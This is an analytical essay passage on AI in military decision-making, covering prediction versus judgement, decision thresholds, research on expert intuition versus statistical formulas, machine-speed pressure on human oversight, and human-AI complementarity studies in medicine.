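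War often lacks both good data and clear judgement. Companies have succeeded with AI where they could collect many similar cases and agree on what counted as success. Wars are rare, and states lie about their strength. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that when a war breaks out, at least one side has probably misjudged the balance of power, since otherwise both would have preferred a deal to the losses of war. Armies, ministries and allies also disagree about what they are fighting for.

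Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 2017 for tasks that suit machine learning. The conditions include well-defined inputs and outputs, many examples, clear feedback on clear goals, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. In Lindsay's view, war fails nearly all of them. Ironically, he notes, if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the problem will change faster and become less suited to AI.

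Some of the eight conditions are now out of date. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also said that suitable tasks shouldn't require long chains of reasoning based on background knowledge or common sense, but language models now handle many tasks that do. The conditions about feedback and change have held up better because they depend more on the world than on the machine, and even a more capable model can't learn from nuclear attacks that never happened.

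The computer scientist David Parnas made a related objection in 1985, when he resigned from a panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed. In Vietnam, programmers had made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a missile defence system would be used in a war lasting only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. Parnas was writing about older software, but his point about testing also applies to trained models.

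### Four kinds of military task

In a 2020 version of their argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how easily people can define what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automate. Example: logistics and administration | Automation is risky. Example: targeting, where a machine may fire on civilians or friendly forces |
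| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together. Example: intelligence and planning | Leave it to people. Example: strategy and command |

Supply officers have years of records and broadly agree on what a good delivery is, so a machine can do much of their work. Targeting is riskier to automate when data are scarce or unreliable. Even with a clear order to hit only enemy vehicles, a machine may then attack the wrong object. Intelligence and planning staff often have more material than anyone can read, but its meaning depends on the mission. Goldfarb and Lindsay would use machines to sort it while people guide and check the machines and notice when a change in the mission has made the data irrelevant.

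A nuclear launch warning belongs at the bottom right. Nightly drone raids start near the same place, but they can move to the top left once the defenders have seen a few hundred and agreed on which objects to shoot down.

The bottom right cell matters most for a security crisis, but it is also the least well supported. Goldfarb and Lindsay say that people have a "comparative advantage" when data are poor and judgement is difficult. In economics, people can have a comparative advantage at a task that machines do better, as long as they are less far behind at it than at other tasks. That is a good reason to assign scarce workers to the task, but a president facing one launch warning isn't allocating scarce workers and would want the most accurate reading available. Sparse data make human predictions worse too, so the case for people in this cell has to rest on the difficulty of judgement.

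*Prediction Machines*, the 2018 book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes a more careful claim. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, the book places the "sweet spot" for AI where data are rich and people can be confident in the predictions. This leaves open whether people deserve more trust than machines when the data are poor.

### How likely an attack has to be before a state acts

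Decision theory gives an exact rule for combining a prediction with a judgement. Suppose a government has received a warning and must either act on it, say by mobilising its army, or wait. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, and count a correct choice as no loss. If the government acts, it loses F whenever the warning is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) · F. If it waits, its expected loss is p · M. Acting is better when

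(1 − p) · F < p · M,

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

The machine estimates p, and people set F and M. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. The commander who thought letting a missile through was ten times worse than shooting down an airliner had F = 1 and M = 10, so the threshold was 1 in 11.

Suppose two governments share a forecast of a 60% chance that their neighbour is about to attack. The first thinks a needless mobilisation would be as bad as being caught unprepared, so F = M and its threshold is 50%. If both losses are set at 1, it expects to lose 0.4 by mobilising and 0.6 by waiting, so it mobilises. The second fears that a needless mobilisation would start a war, so it sets F at nine times M, which raises its threshold to 90%. With M still at 1, it expects to lose 3.6 by mobilising and 0.6 by waiting, so it waits.

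Neither government has made a mistake about the facts, and a more accurate machine might well give them the same 60%. This is the best argument for keeping judgement separate from prediction. If both governments used the same system to recommend whether to mobilise, at least one would get advice that didn't fit its priorities.

However, the same rule casts doubt on the idea that better prediction makes judgement more valuable. The two governments choose differently only when the forecast is between 50% and 90%. If new intelligence raises it to 95%, both mobilise, and if new intelligence lowers it to 5%, both wait. A perfect forecast would always be 0% or 100%, so the ratio of F to M wouldn't affect this choice.

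Economists have found that better prediction can make human judgement either more or less valuable. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) models someone choosing between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. Judgement in this model is the effort of working out those payoffs. Better prediction can make that effort more worthwhile, because thinking through a situation is more useful if you will know when you are in it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. One possible explanation for this limit is that a minister who can't work out the payoffs at all will probably take the safe option whatever the forecast. Judgement in a security crisis is often very difficult, so prediction and judgement may not be complements in the very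 cases where Goldfarb and Lindsay most want a person to decide.

The rule also covers only two options, but a government usually has more, and choosing among them takes judgement even if an attack is certain. And it leaves out that acting can change p, because a neighbour that sees an army mobilising may decide to strike first.

### More complicated armies and new targets

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make military organisations more complicated, and they expect enemies to attack the data and judgement it depends on.

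The first forecast depends on whether commanders can define their judgement in advance. If they can, one decision at the top can govern thousands of machine actions, and power moves towards headquarters. If they can't, somebody has to judge each case, often a junior soldier close to the fighting. Goldfarb and Lindsay borrow the phrase "strategic corporal" from Charles Krulak, a US Marine general who argued that small decisions by junior troops could have large political effects. With AI, the corporal would also have to tell whether the data behind a prediction were sound, and perhaps reprogram the system when they weren't. More people would have a say in each decision, which could slow it down and leave nobody clearly responsible.

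There are some signs of this. *From Reliability to Fit* describes the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, which joins previously separate systems and uses AI to build one continuous picture of operations. Connecting so many systems gives more units a stake in each other's data. But headquarters were growing before AI arrived, and language models could also do some of the coordinating that staff officers now do. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

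An enemy can corrupt the data that predictions rely on, but it can also make people's judgements harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to put their forces where attacking them would be morally controversial, and to try to split alliances and turn the public against the war. Wars fought with AI could then drag on without a clear result, contrary to the common expectation that AI will make them short.

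On the data side, IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that tampered or outdated data can pass straight through military systems that advise commanders. It adds that one of these systems, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. On the judgement side, Lindsay's *The More Dismal Science* (2024) cites research finding that militants under drone attack tend to attack civilians more often. That fits the forecast that an enemy who can't beat the machines will look for other targets. But those drones had human pilots, so the finding concerns remote warfare more than AI.

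### Whether machines can take over judgement as well

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that some judgement can be written down in advance, and they use medicine as a comparison. Some diagnoses have one clear treatment, so the developer of a diagnostic AI could build that treatment in and the doctor would have little to add. But the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor still has to choose.

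Armed forces already write down some of their judgement as rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire. The US National Defense University recommends going further and building legal and policy limits into AI models' objectives and escalation thresholds, because limits work better there than in occasional outside reviews. Officials would then set F and M in the rule above before the crisis, and the machine would apply them.

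The people who set a machine's goal may choose the wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* gives the example of the "body count" that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, used to measure progress in Vietnam. Officers could count enemy dead, but killing more of them didn't bring the United States closer to winning. A machine given that goal would have pursued it more efficiently. People made this mistake without AI, however, so fixed goals are a risk whether people or machines pursue them.

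A machine could also estimate the losses from people's past choices. Suppose a commander reliably fires at objects with a 30% chance of being missiles and holds fire at 20%. The commander's threshold for firing lies between the two, so they must think a miss is about 2.3 to 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Economists call this method revealed preference. It works only with accurate information about what the commander believed. A commander who fired at the 30% object after misreading it as a 60% one would seem to care more about misses than they do. The method also requires a record of choices, and no leader has a record of responding to nuclear attacks.

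Language models have made the boundary between prediction and judgement harder to draw. Goldfarb and Lindsay were thinking of systems that fill in missing information, but a general can ask a language model what to do and get an answer with reasons. In an interview broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2026), an analyst named language models among the tools US forces were using in the war with Iran, for purposes including decision support.

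A model's recommendation implies a view about how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. If a model advises mobilising on a 60% forecast, the advice implies that a false alarm is less than one and a half times as bad as a miss. That ratio comes from the model's training and the wording of the question, not from a minister's choice, and a minister who sees only the advice can't see it. Researchers have begun to measure such leanings in simulated crises. Governments could reduce the problem by asking the model only for probabilities and deciding for themselves how bad each error would be. They would still depend on the model for the list of options, which is the "triage trap" described in War on the Rocks. Rules about who has the authority to decide don't prevent this, because they assume the commander can see the options.

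Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have changed their emphasis. Their paper *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) compares AI to an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in everything that can be done on a computer, which goes far beyond prediction. Another of their 2025 papers, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, splits judgement in two. Opportunity judgement is the ability to spot a chance to start or improve something, and in their model it always becomes more valuable as machines improve. Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take in a given situation, and it may or may not become more valuable.

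The 2022 argument was mostly about payoff judgement, which includes choosing F and M. John McCone's question in 1962 about what the Soviet air-defence batteries in Cuba were guarding looks more like opportunity judgement, since he saw a question worth asking that his analysts had missed. The 2025 model describes people improving tasks at work, so applying it to war takes some caution. Still, it gives little support to a general claim that AI makes human judgement more valuable. On the podcast episode *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb also agreed with criticism of the idea that augmentation is good and automation bad.

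Lindsay has stayed closer to the original position. In 2024 he wrote that AI can help evaluate intelligence but cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for, or how much risk to accept when threatening another state. He later called decision support systems "where the real action is", according to Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026). He meant back-office work such as intelligence analysis and planning, where he and Goldfarb had expected people and machines to work together.

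### When people disagree about the goals

The best argument against automating judgement is that in a crisis there may be no agreed goals to automate. Lindsay points out that a state would like more power, more influence, lower costs and less uncertainty, but can't have them all at once. A state that wants more influence, for example, generally has to accept a greater risk of war. The model of the conflict doesn't determine which of these to prefer. AI may add to the disagreements, because states can now quarrel over chips, data and talent, and because Taiwan's chip factories give the United States more reason to care about Taiwan.

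Goals also change during a crisis. When President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and his advisers first leaned towards an air strike. Within a week he had chosen a naval blockade, and by the end he had secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. If officials had fixed the loss assigned to each outcome on the first day, they would probably have got it wrong. Better prediction explains part of the change, since the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. But Kennedy also had to decide what he was willing to give up, and he couldn't have learned that from more photographs of Cuba.

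The machine's forecast is useful even when ministers disagree about how much risk justifies mobilising. If some would mobilise at 50% and others only at 90%, a forecast of 95% lets them all agree, and one of 70% shows them that they are arguing about priorities. They could then stop disputing the intelligence. This works only if they accept the forecast. A minister who doesn't want to mobilise may be tempted to call the 70% an exaggeration, and would then be predicting as well as judging.

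Kennedy had 13 days to decide what to do in the Cuban missile crisis. The operators in Abu Dhabi often have 90 seconds, and a president facing incoming missiles might have a few minutes. That is too little time to work out, without preparation, how many civilian deaths to risk when the alarm might be false. A government that wants human judgement in a crisis that fast has to do most of the judging beforehand. Once it has written down its decisions clearly enough for an officer to follow, a machine could follow them too.

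## The case against trusting human intuition

Officials who want a person to decide in a crisis often count on that person's intuition, the sense that something is wrong before anyone can explain why. In three articles published in September 2024 in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras argued that American policy on military AI assumes that human intuition is superior, and that the armed forces should treat this assumption as "a theory to be tested".

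Hill and Gerras accept that people might win such a test. But a country that assumes machines can't match human intuition won't try to build ones that can, so it will never find out whether it was right, and its rivals may be less cautious about trying.

### Three kinds of intuition

People who praise intuition can mean quite different things by it, and Hill and Gerras have a separate answer to each.

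Some people use "intuition" in a metaphysical sense, to mean access to the truth through a spiritual source. Most Americans believe in the human soul, and someone who thinks God guides people's consciences may well doubt that a machine could receive that guidance. Hill and Gerras object that no contest between people and machines would change this person's mind, so the belief is a poor basis for choosing which technology to develop. That is a fair reply to the claim that people decide more accurately, but it doesn't answer someone who objects on religious grounds to machines killing people, because that person can accept that the machines are more accurate.

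Others mean evolutionary intuition, the gut feelings that helped our ancestors survive. Hill and Gerras reply that these feelings evolved for a very different world and rely on mental shortcuts that often mislead us. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that leaders turn to intuition most when they are most uncertain, because it gives them a confidence that the facts don't. Some defenders of gut feelings argue that AI can't match human intuition because it never went through human evolution. Hill and Gerras think this confuses how a machine works with how well it works, since a warning system doesn't have to feel afraid to tell a missile from an airliner.

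Expert intuition, which people acquire through long practice, matters most in a security crisis. Hill and Gerras accept that it may prove a real human advantage. Their doubts come from psychology, where one line of research began with experts who performed badly and another with experts who performed remarkably well.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, someone puts the facts into a formula or looks up the answer in a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports that Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two methods, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as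 the experts or more accurate.

One of these studies predicted the grades of 162 new students at Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers, along with personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For men, the equation's predictions correlated with the actual grades at .45, compared with .35 for the counsellors (0 would be useless and 1 perfect). For women, the two methods were almost equal, at .70 and .69.

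Meehl didn't think this justified a sweeping rule. Nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from mental illness, and he knew little about how skilled some of the experts were.

He also explained when a person should overrule a formula, using an example he set out most fully in a 1957 article. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none came up in the hundreds of cases behind it. But the sociologist doesn't need such cases to overrule it, because everyone knows that a broken leg makes it hard to go out.

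In a broken-leg case, a person rightly overrules a formula because of a rare fact that the formula doesn't contain. The professor's broken leg is a safe exception because anyone can check it and its effect is nearly certain. A general's feeling that an enemy isn't the type to attack has neither advantage. Experts who can make exceptions may also make too many. In another study that Meehl reviewed, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the result was only borderline significant.

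Later research mostly confirmed Meehl's conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had already described the review's 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8, or 6%. A gap such as that between 50% and 60% correct counted as clear. Other ways of analysing the studies raised the experts' share to as much as 16%.

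The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. Their training and experience made little difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also reports that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

Nearly half of the 136 comparisons between formulas and experts were ties. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper than experts. That makes sense for a clinic, but saving a few officers' time hardly matters when a government is deciding whether it is under attack.

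### Why even crude formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at how good a formula has to be to beat an expert. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes instead put all the items on a common scale and gave each the same weight. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had also tried random weights. They made sure only that each weight had the right direction, so that a better test score, for example, always raised the prediction.

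Even crude formulas can predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of them. A formula with fitted weights reached .38, and one with equal weights reached .48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students. Across five studies, formulas with random weights beat the average expert in four and tied in the other.

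One reason is consistency. An expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers, while a formula always gives the same one. Suppose an expert follows a sensible rule, but tiredness, mood and irrelevant details add random error. Then

r(expert) = r(rule) × R,

where each r is a correlation with the truth and R is the correlation between the expert's predictions and the rule. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades with an average correlation of .33. Researchers then built a formula to imitate each of the 80, and the formulas averaged .50. On this account R was about .66, so inconsistency cost the students a third of the accuracy that their own rules could have given them.

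The exact weights also matter less than one might think. If two facts are unrelated, the scores from a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still have a correlation of .80.

Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they found. In a study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each one and rated how severe the case was. The severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the recorded features did, but it needed trained doctors to identify those features.

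### What fire commanders notice

Gary Klein started with experts who seemed to do well. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study commissioned by the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about difficult incidents. They expected the commanders to have compared two options each time, but they found signs of any comparison in fewer than 12% of 156 decisions. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what usually worked.

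Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander sees that a fire resembles ones he has dealt with before. From the resemblance he judges what he can hope to achieve, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what to try first. He then imagines carrying out that action and, if it seems to work, gives the order. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan to fix it, and he turns to another option only if he can't. When the fire doesn't behave as expected, he knows he may have misread it.

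Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells a case from the Army report. A lieutenant's crew sprayed water on flames in a living room, but the fire didn't react, even after they moved the hose. The room was getting hotter and had become oddly quiet. Without knowing why, the lieutenant ordered everyone out. A minute after they had regrouped outside, the floor collapsed.

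Ideally, a human in the loop would do something like this when a machine's picture of events doesn't make sense. But Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide and didn't compare their decisions with a formula's. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, which picks out the best people available but doesn't show whether a machine would do better. People may also be more likely to remember running from a floor that collapsed than from one that held.

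### Where intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, so he and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about the situation calls up the answer from memory. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice to learn them. They also mention good feedback as a factor, and Hill and Gerras treat prompt, clear feedback as a separate condition.

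Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if they have little of it. Fire commanders have good reason to trust their intuition, since fires follow physical laws and a commander sees many of them. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's study had much less reason to trust theirs, as their long-term forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

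Among security tasks, air defence under regular attack comes closest to meeting the conditions. Operators get plenty of practice and quick feedback, and the cues are fairly reliable because drones and missiles fly differently from airliners. Operators may have to relearn some of these cues when the enemy buys a new drone. In peacetime they get little practice with real attacks, so their intuition is less trustworthy when a crisis begins.

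A review of expertise that Kahneman and Klein cite found real skill among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A photo interpreter can study a missile site that stays still in the picture, and a later photograph can confirm what it is. Analysts who warn of a crisis have to judge a foreign leader's intentions, which can change overnight, and they may never learn what those intentions were.

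People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. In the spring of 1973, the head of Israeli military intelligence thought an Egyptian attack unlikely when others were worried. No attack came, which made his judgement look better than it was. In October he again thought an attack unlikely, and Egypt attacked. Kahneman and Klein call environments with misleading feedback "wicked", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is a doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease, which made his hunches seem correct.

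Officers who watch for a nuclear attack can practise recognising false alarms but not real attacks, because every warning so far has been false. When a faulty sensor or a harmless rocket launch triggers a warning, they find out within about half an hour that no missiles have landed. An officer who dismissed every warning would have a perfect record, as would a formula that always answered "false alarm", but neither would detect a real attack.

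### From exam grades to missile warnings

Hill and Gerras argue that war rarely offers the conditions for expert intuition, so people can't count on an advantage over machines in war. This seems right, but it doesn't give machines the advantage, because formulas need thousands of records to find a faint pattern.

Meehl's comparisons also began after somebody had decided what to predict, such as first-year grades, and had collected facts that might bear on it. In a crisis, these steps can be the hardest part, as they were for John McCone and his analysts in 1962. A formula using only the facts the analysts thought important could have been perfectly consistent and still wrong. Language models can now read raw reports and suggest what to look for, but research on simple formulas can't show how well they do this.

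In a passage that appears in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24 19 OODDA Flux and the Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024), the defence writers George Galdorisi and Sam Tangredi note that famous AI successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue had complete information and rules that never changed. They ask whether a person who can doubt their own plan might do better when information is scarce enough. Programs have since beaten professionals at poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. But the rules of poker are fixed, and a program can play millions of hands.

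Probabilities matter even when someone makes a decision only once, though defenders of intuition sometimes say that statistics don't apply to crises because each one is unique. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette. He can choose a revolver with five bullets and one empty chamber or one with one bullet and five empty chambers. Although he will play only once, he should obviously choose the revolver with one bullet.

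That shows odds matter in a single case. But the prisoner can count the bullets, while a president who receives a launch warning has to decide which past cases to compare it with. The share of real attacks among all past warnings is zero. Warnings during a war between two nuclear powers might be the most important comparison, but there are too few of them to give a useful figure. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that choosing the right comparison group is a problem.

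Hill and Gerras reply that AI no longer always needs large amounts of relevant data. They point to few-shot learning, in which a model handles a new task after a handful of examples, and zero-shot learning, in which it needs none. Both work because the model has already learned general patterns from a huge amount of other material. A language model has no example of a nuclear war to learn from, but its training data may include accounts of more conflicts than any general could read about. This is a big improvement on the formulas of Meehl's day. But without real cases, nobody can check whether those patterns carry over to a nuclear crisis. By Hill and Gerras's own standard, the claim that machines would do better in such a crisis is also a theory to be tested.

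Dawes's work suggests a simpler way to predict with little data. Fitting weights reliably takes at least 15 to 20 cases for each piece of information, but equal weights only require knowing whether each piece makes an attack more or less likely. An intelligence agency could list the signs of a coming attack and count how many are present. In October 1973 the count would have been high, because Egyptian troops had massed at the Suez Canal and the families of Soviet advisers were leaving. But Egyptian troops had massed there for exercises before, so a rule sensitive enough to catch the attack might also have raised several false alarms.

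Hill and Gerras also point out that war tends to kill people who make bad decisions, while an AI can survive its mistakes and learn from them. It could make many of those mistakes in a simulation. Programs became extremely good at the board game Go by playing against themselves, but Go's rules are known exactly, whereas the rules of a simulated war come from its designers. In 1973 Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war without long-range aircraft that it didn't yet have. A program trained in a simulation built on that assumption would have learned from millions of simulated wars that Israel was safe. Human wargames can contain the same mistake, but officers play far fewer of them.

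### When the machine sets the pace

In their second article, Hill and Gerras suppose that people have some advantage over machines and ask whether it would last in a fast war. They doubt that people and machines would complement each other just because they have different strengths. With large numbers of sensors and drones, machines could require decisions faster than people can make them. Decisions would pile up, and each delay would make the next decision more out of date.

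Officers facing a backlog of cases would probably find ways to clear it. They might approve recommendations in batches without knowing what each one contains, or accept them without proper checks. They might also change the system's settings without permission, for example so that it passes fewer cases to a person. A person would still officially be in control, but the machine would be making most of the decisions.

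For evidence, Hill and Gerras cite two people who used Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One said there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. The other spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". One officer would need 200 hours to get through 36,000 targets at that rate, and 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes each.

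These accounts don't show that the pace of war forced such hasty approval, because commanders could have approved fewer targets or assigned more people to check them. Operators facing an incoming missile can't slow it down, so Hill and Gerras's argument is much more convincing for missile defence than for choosing whom to bomb. It is weaker still for a nuclear launch by a state with a secure second strike.

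A War Room podcast with Hill and Gerras states their case as "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, their colleagues Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf draw the opposite lesson from many wargames. They worry that machines will rush people into decisions that make sense on the battlefield but are disastrous for the wider war. Both pairs think people decide badly at machine speed, but they disagree about whether a state can slow down without losing. The answer depends on the weapon and on what the enemy does.

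Hill and Gerras add that putting a person in charge might not make decisions more humane. They cite an experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people saw job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If officers react the same way to targets that an AI has picked, they may care less about the people they are about to kill. Hiring is very different from military targeting, so this result is only a reason to run the experiment with officers. Hill and Gerras think a machine that gives weight to human lives might make more compassionate choices than a person with an AI adviser.

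Hill and Gerras believe AI with the authority to kill is probably inevitable. In their third article (2024), they urge the United States to prepare for it but also call for arms control, so they presumably think governments still have some control over such weapons.

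## When a person and a machine together do better than either

Hill and Gerras doubted that people and machines would complement each other just because they have different strengths. Researchers have now tested this in well over a hundred experiments, mostly on tasks such as reading scans or spotting fake reviews. The average result is disappointing, but some combinations clearly succeed, and researchers have recently explained fairly precisely why these succeed and others fail.

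### What the reviews found

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers reported 106 experiments that measured how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many experiments had several versions, which gave 370 comparisons. To put results from tasks as different as reading hospital scans and judging hotel reviews on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

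The combinations of a person and an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can improve just by following a more accurate AI, so the gain over people alone is less impressive than it looks.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but it fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. Thomas Malone, one of the reviewers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, the accuracy argument for keeping a person involved gets weaker as machines improve, because the person helps most when the machine is less accurate.

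The kind of task also mattered. Combinations did worse by 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Security crises involve both kinds, since drafting options for a minister is a creative task and deciding whether a radar track is a missile is a choice between fixed options.

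Most of the systems in that review were older than today's language models. The 2026 update on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, for which AI agents searched and read the papers, found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments. Combinations scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the person or machine alone, whichever was better. The shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Medical reviews report similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always beat the model alone.

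The update found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. The update's finding modestly supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's proposal to divide the work rather than have a person check the machine's answer. But it is only an association, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

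People in most of these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 review. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Ten studies did tell them, at least in some versions. In those versions, the person and machine together scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone, compared with 0.17 below it elsewhere, although a difference of zero is just within the margin of error.

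Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, combinations scored 0.30 above the better party, and with explanations alone they scored 0.31 below it. Perhaps people who never learn the right answer can't tell a sound explanation from a persuasive one. No study varied the feedback on purpose, so this too is only an association. If it holds up, explanations may help air-defence crews under nightly attack, who get frequent feedback, but could mislead officers watching for a nuclear launch, who get very little.

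### Eight ways a decision can turn out

Averages don't explain why one team succeeds and another fails, so Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) examine individual cases in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* For each case, they record the answer the person gives before seeing the machine's, then the machine's answer, then the final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, so there are eight patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of their medical studies.

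| Person alone | Machine | Final decision | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a shared mistake | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | corrected a shared mistake | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | wrongly overruled the machine | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | rightly gave way | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrongly gave way | 21 | 540 |
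| right | wrong | right | rightly overruled the machine | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | dropped a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |

Human correction means that when the person and the machine disagree and the final decision follows the person, the machine is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic correction means that the person is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the machine instead.

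Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions settle the matter, as long as the final decision never departs from an answer that the person and the machine share. Under that assumption, complementarity holds exactly when both corrections do. The proof is mostly counting. Cases in which the machine and the final decision are both right add equally to both scores, so they cancel out, and what remains is

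(final decisions right) − (machine right) = (rightly overruled) − (wrongly overruled).

In the same way,

(final decisions right) − (person right) = (rightly gave way) − (wrongly gave way).

The team beats the machine if the first difference is positive, and it beats the person if the second difference is positive. If the machine is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the machine also beats the person, so only the first difference needs checking.

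In practice, people sometimes abandon an answer even though the machine gave the same one. Each shared right answer that the person drops lowers both differences by one, and each shared mistake that the person corrects raises both by one.

### Radiologists and endoscopists

In the MRI study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions with advice from a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had set. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of those cases, and were right in 202 and wrong in 238. Overriding the AI therefore left them with 36 fewer correct answers than accepting its advice would have. When they had first agreed with the AI, they abandoned 11 right answers and corrected only one mistake, a net loss of another 10 correct answers.

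Of 1,548 cases, the AI got 80% right, the radiologists alone 76%, and the radiologists with the AI 77%. The radiologists improved with the AI's help but still got 46 fewer cases right than the AI alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. A hospital that looked only at the radiologists' improvement would have called this a success.

The colorectal study, which Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had much better results. Using a real AI tool, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips. When they overruled the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. When they deferred to it, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 80%.

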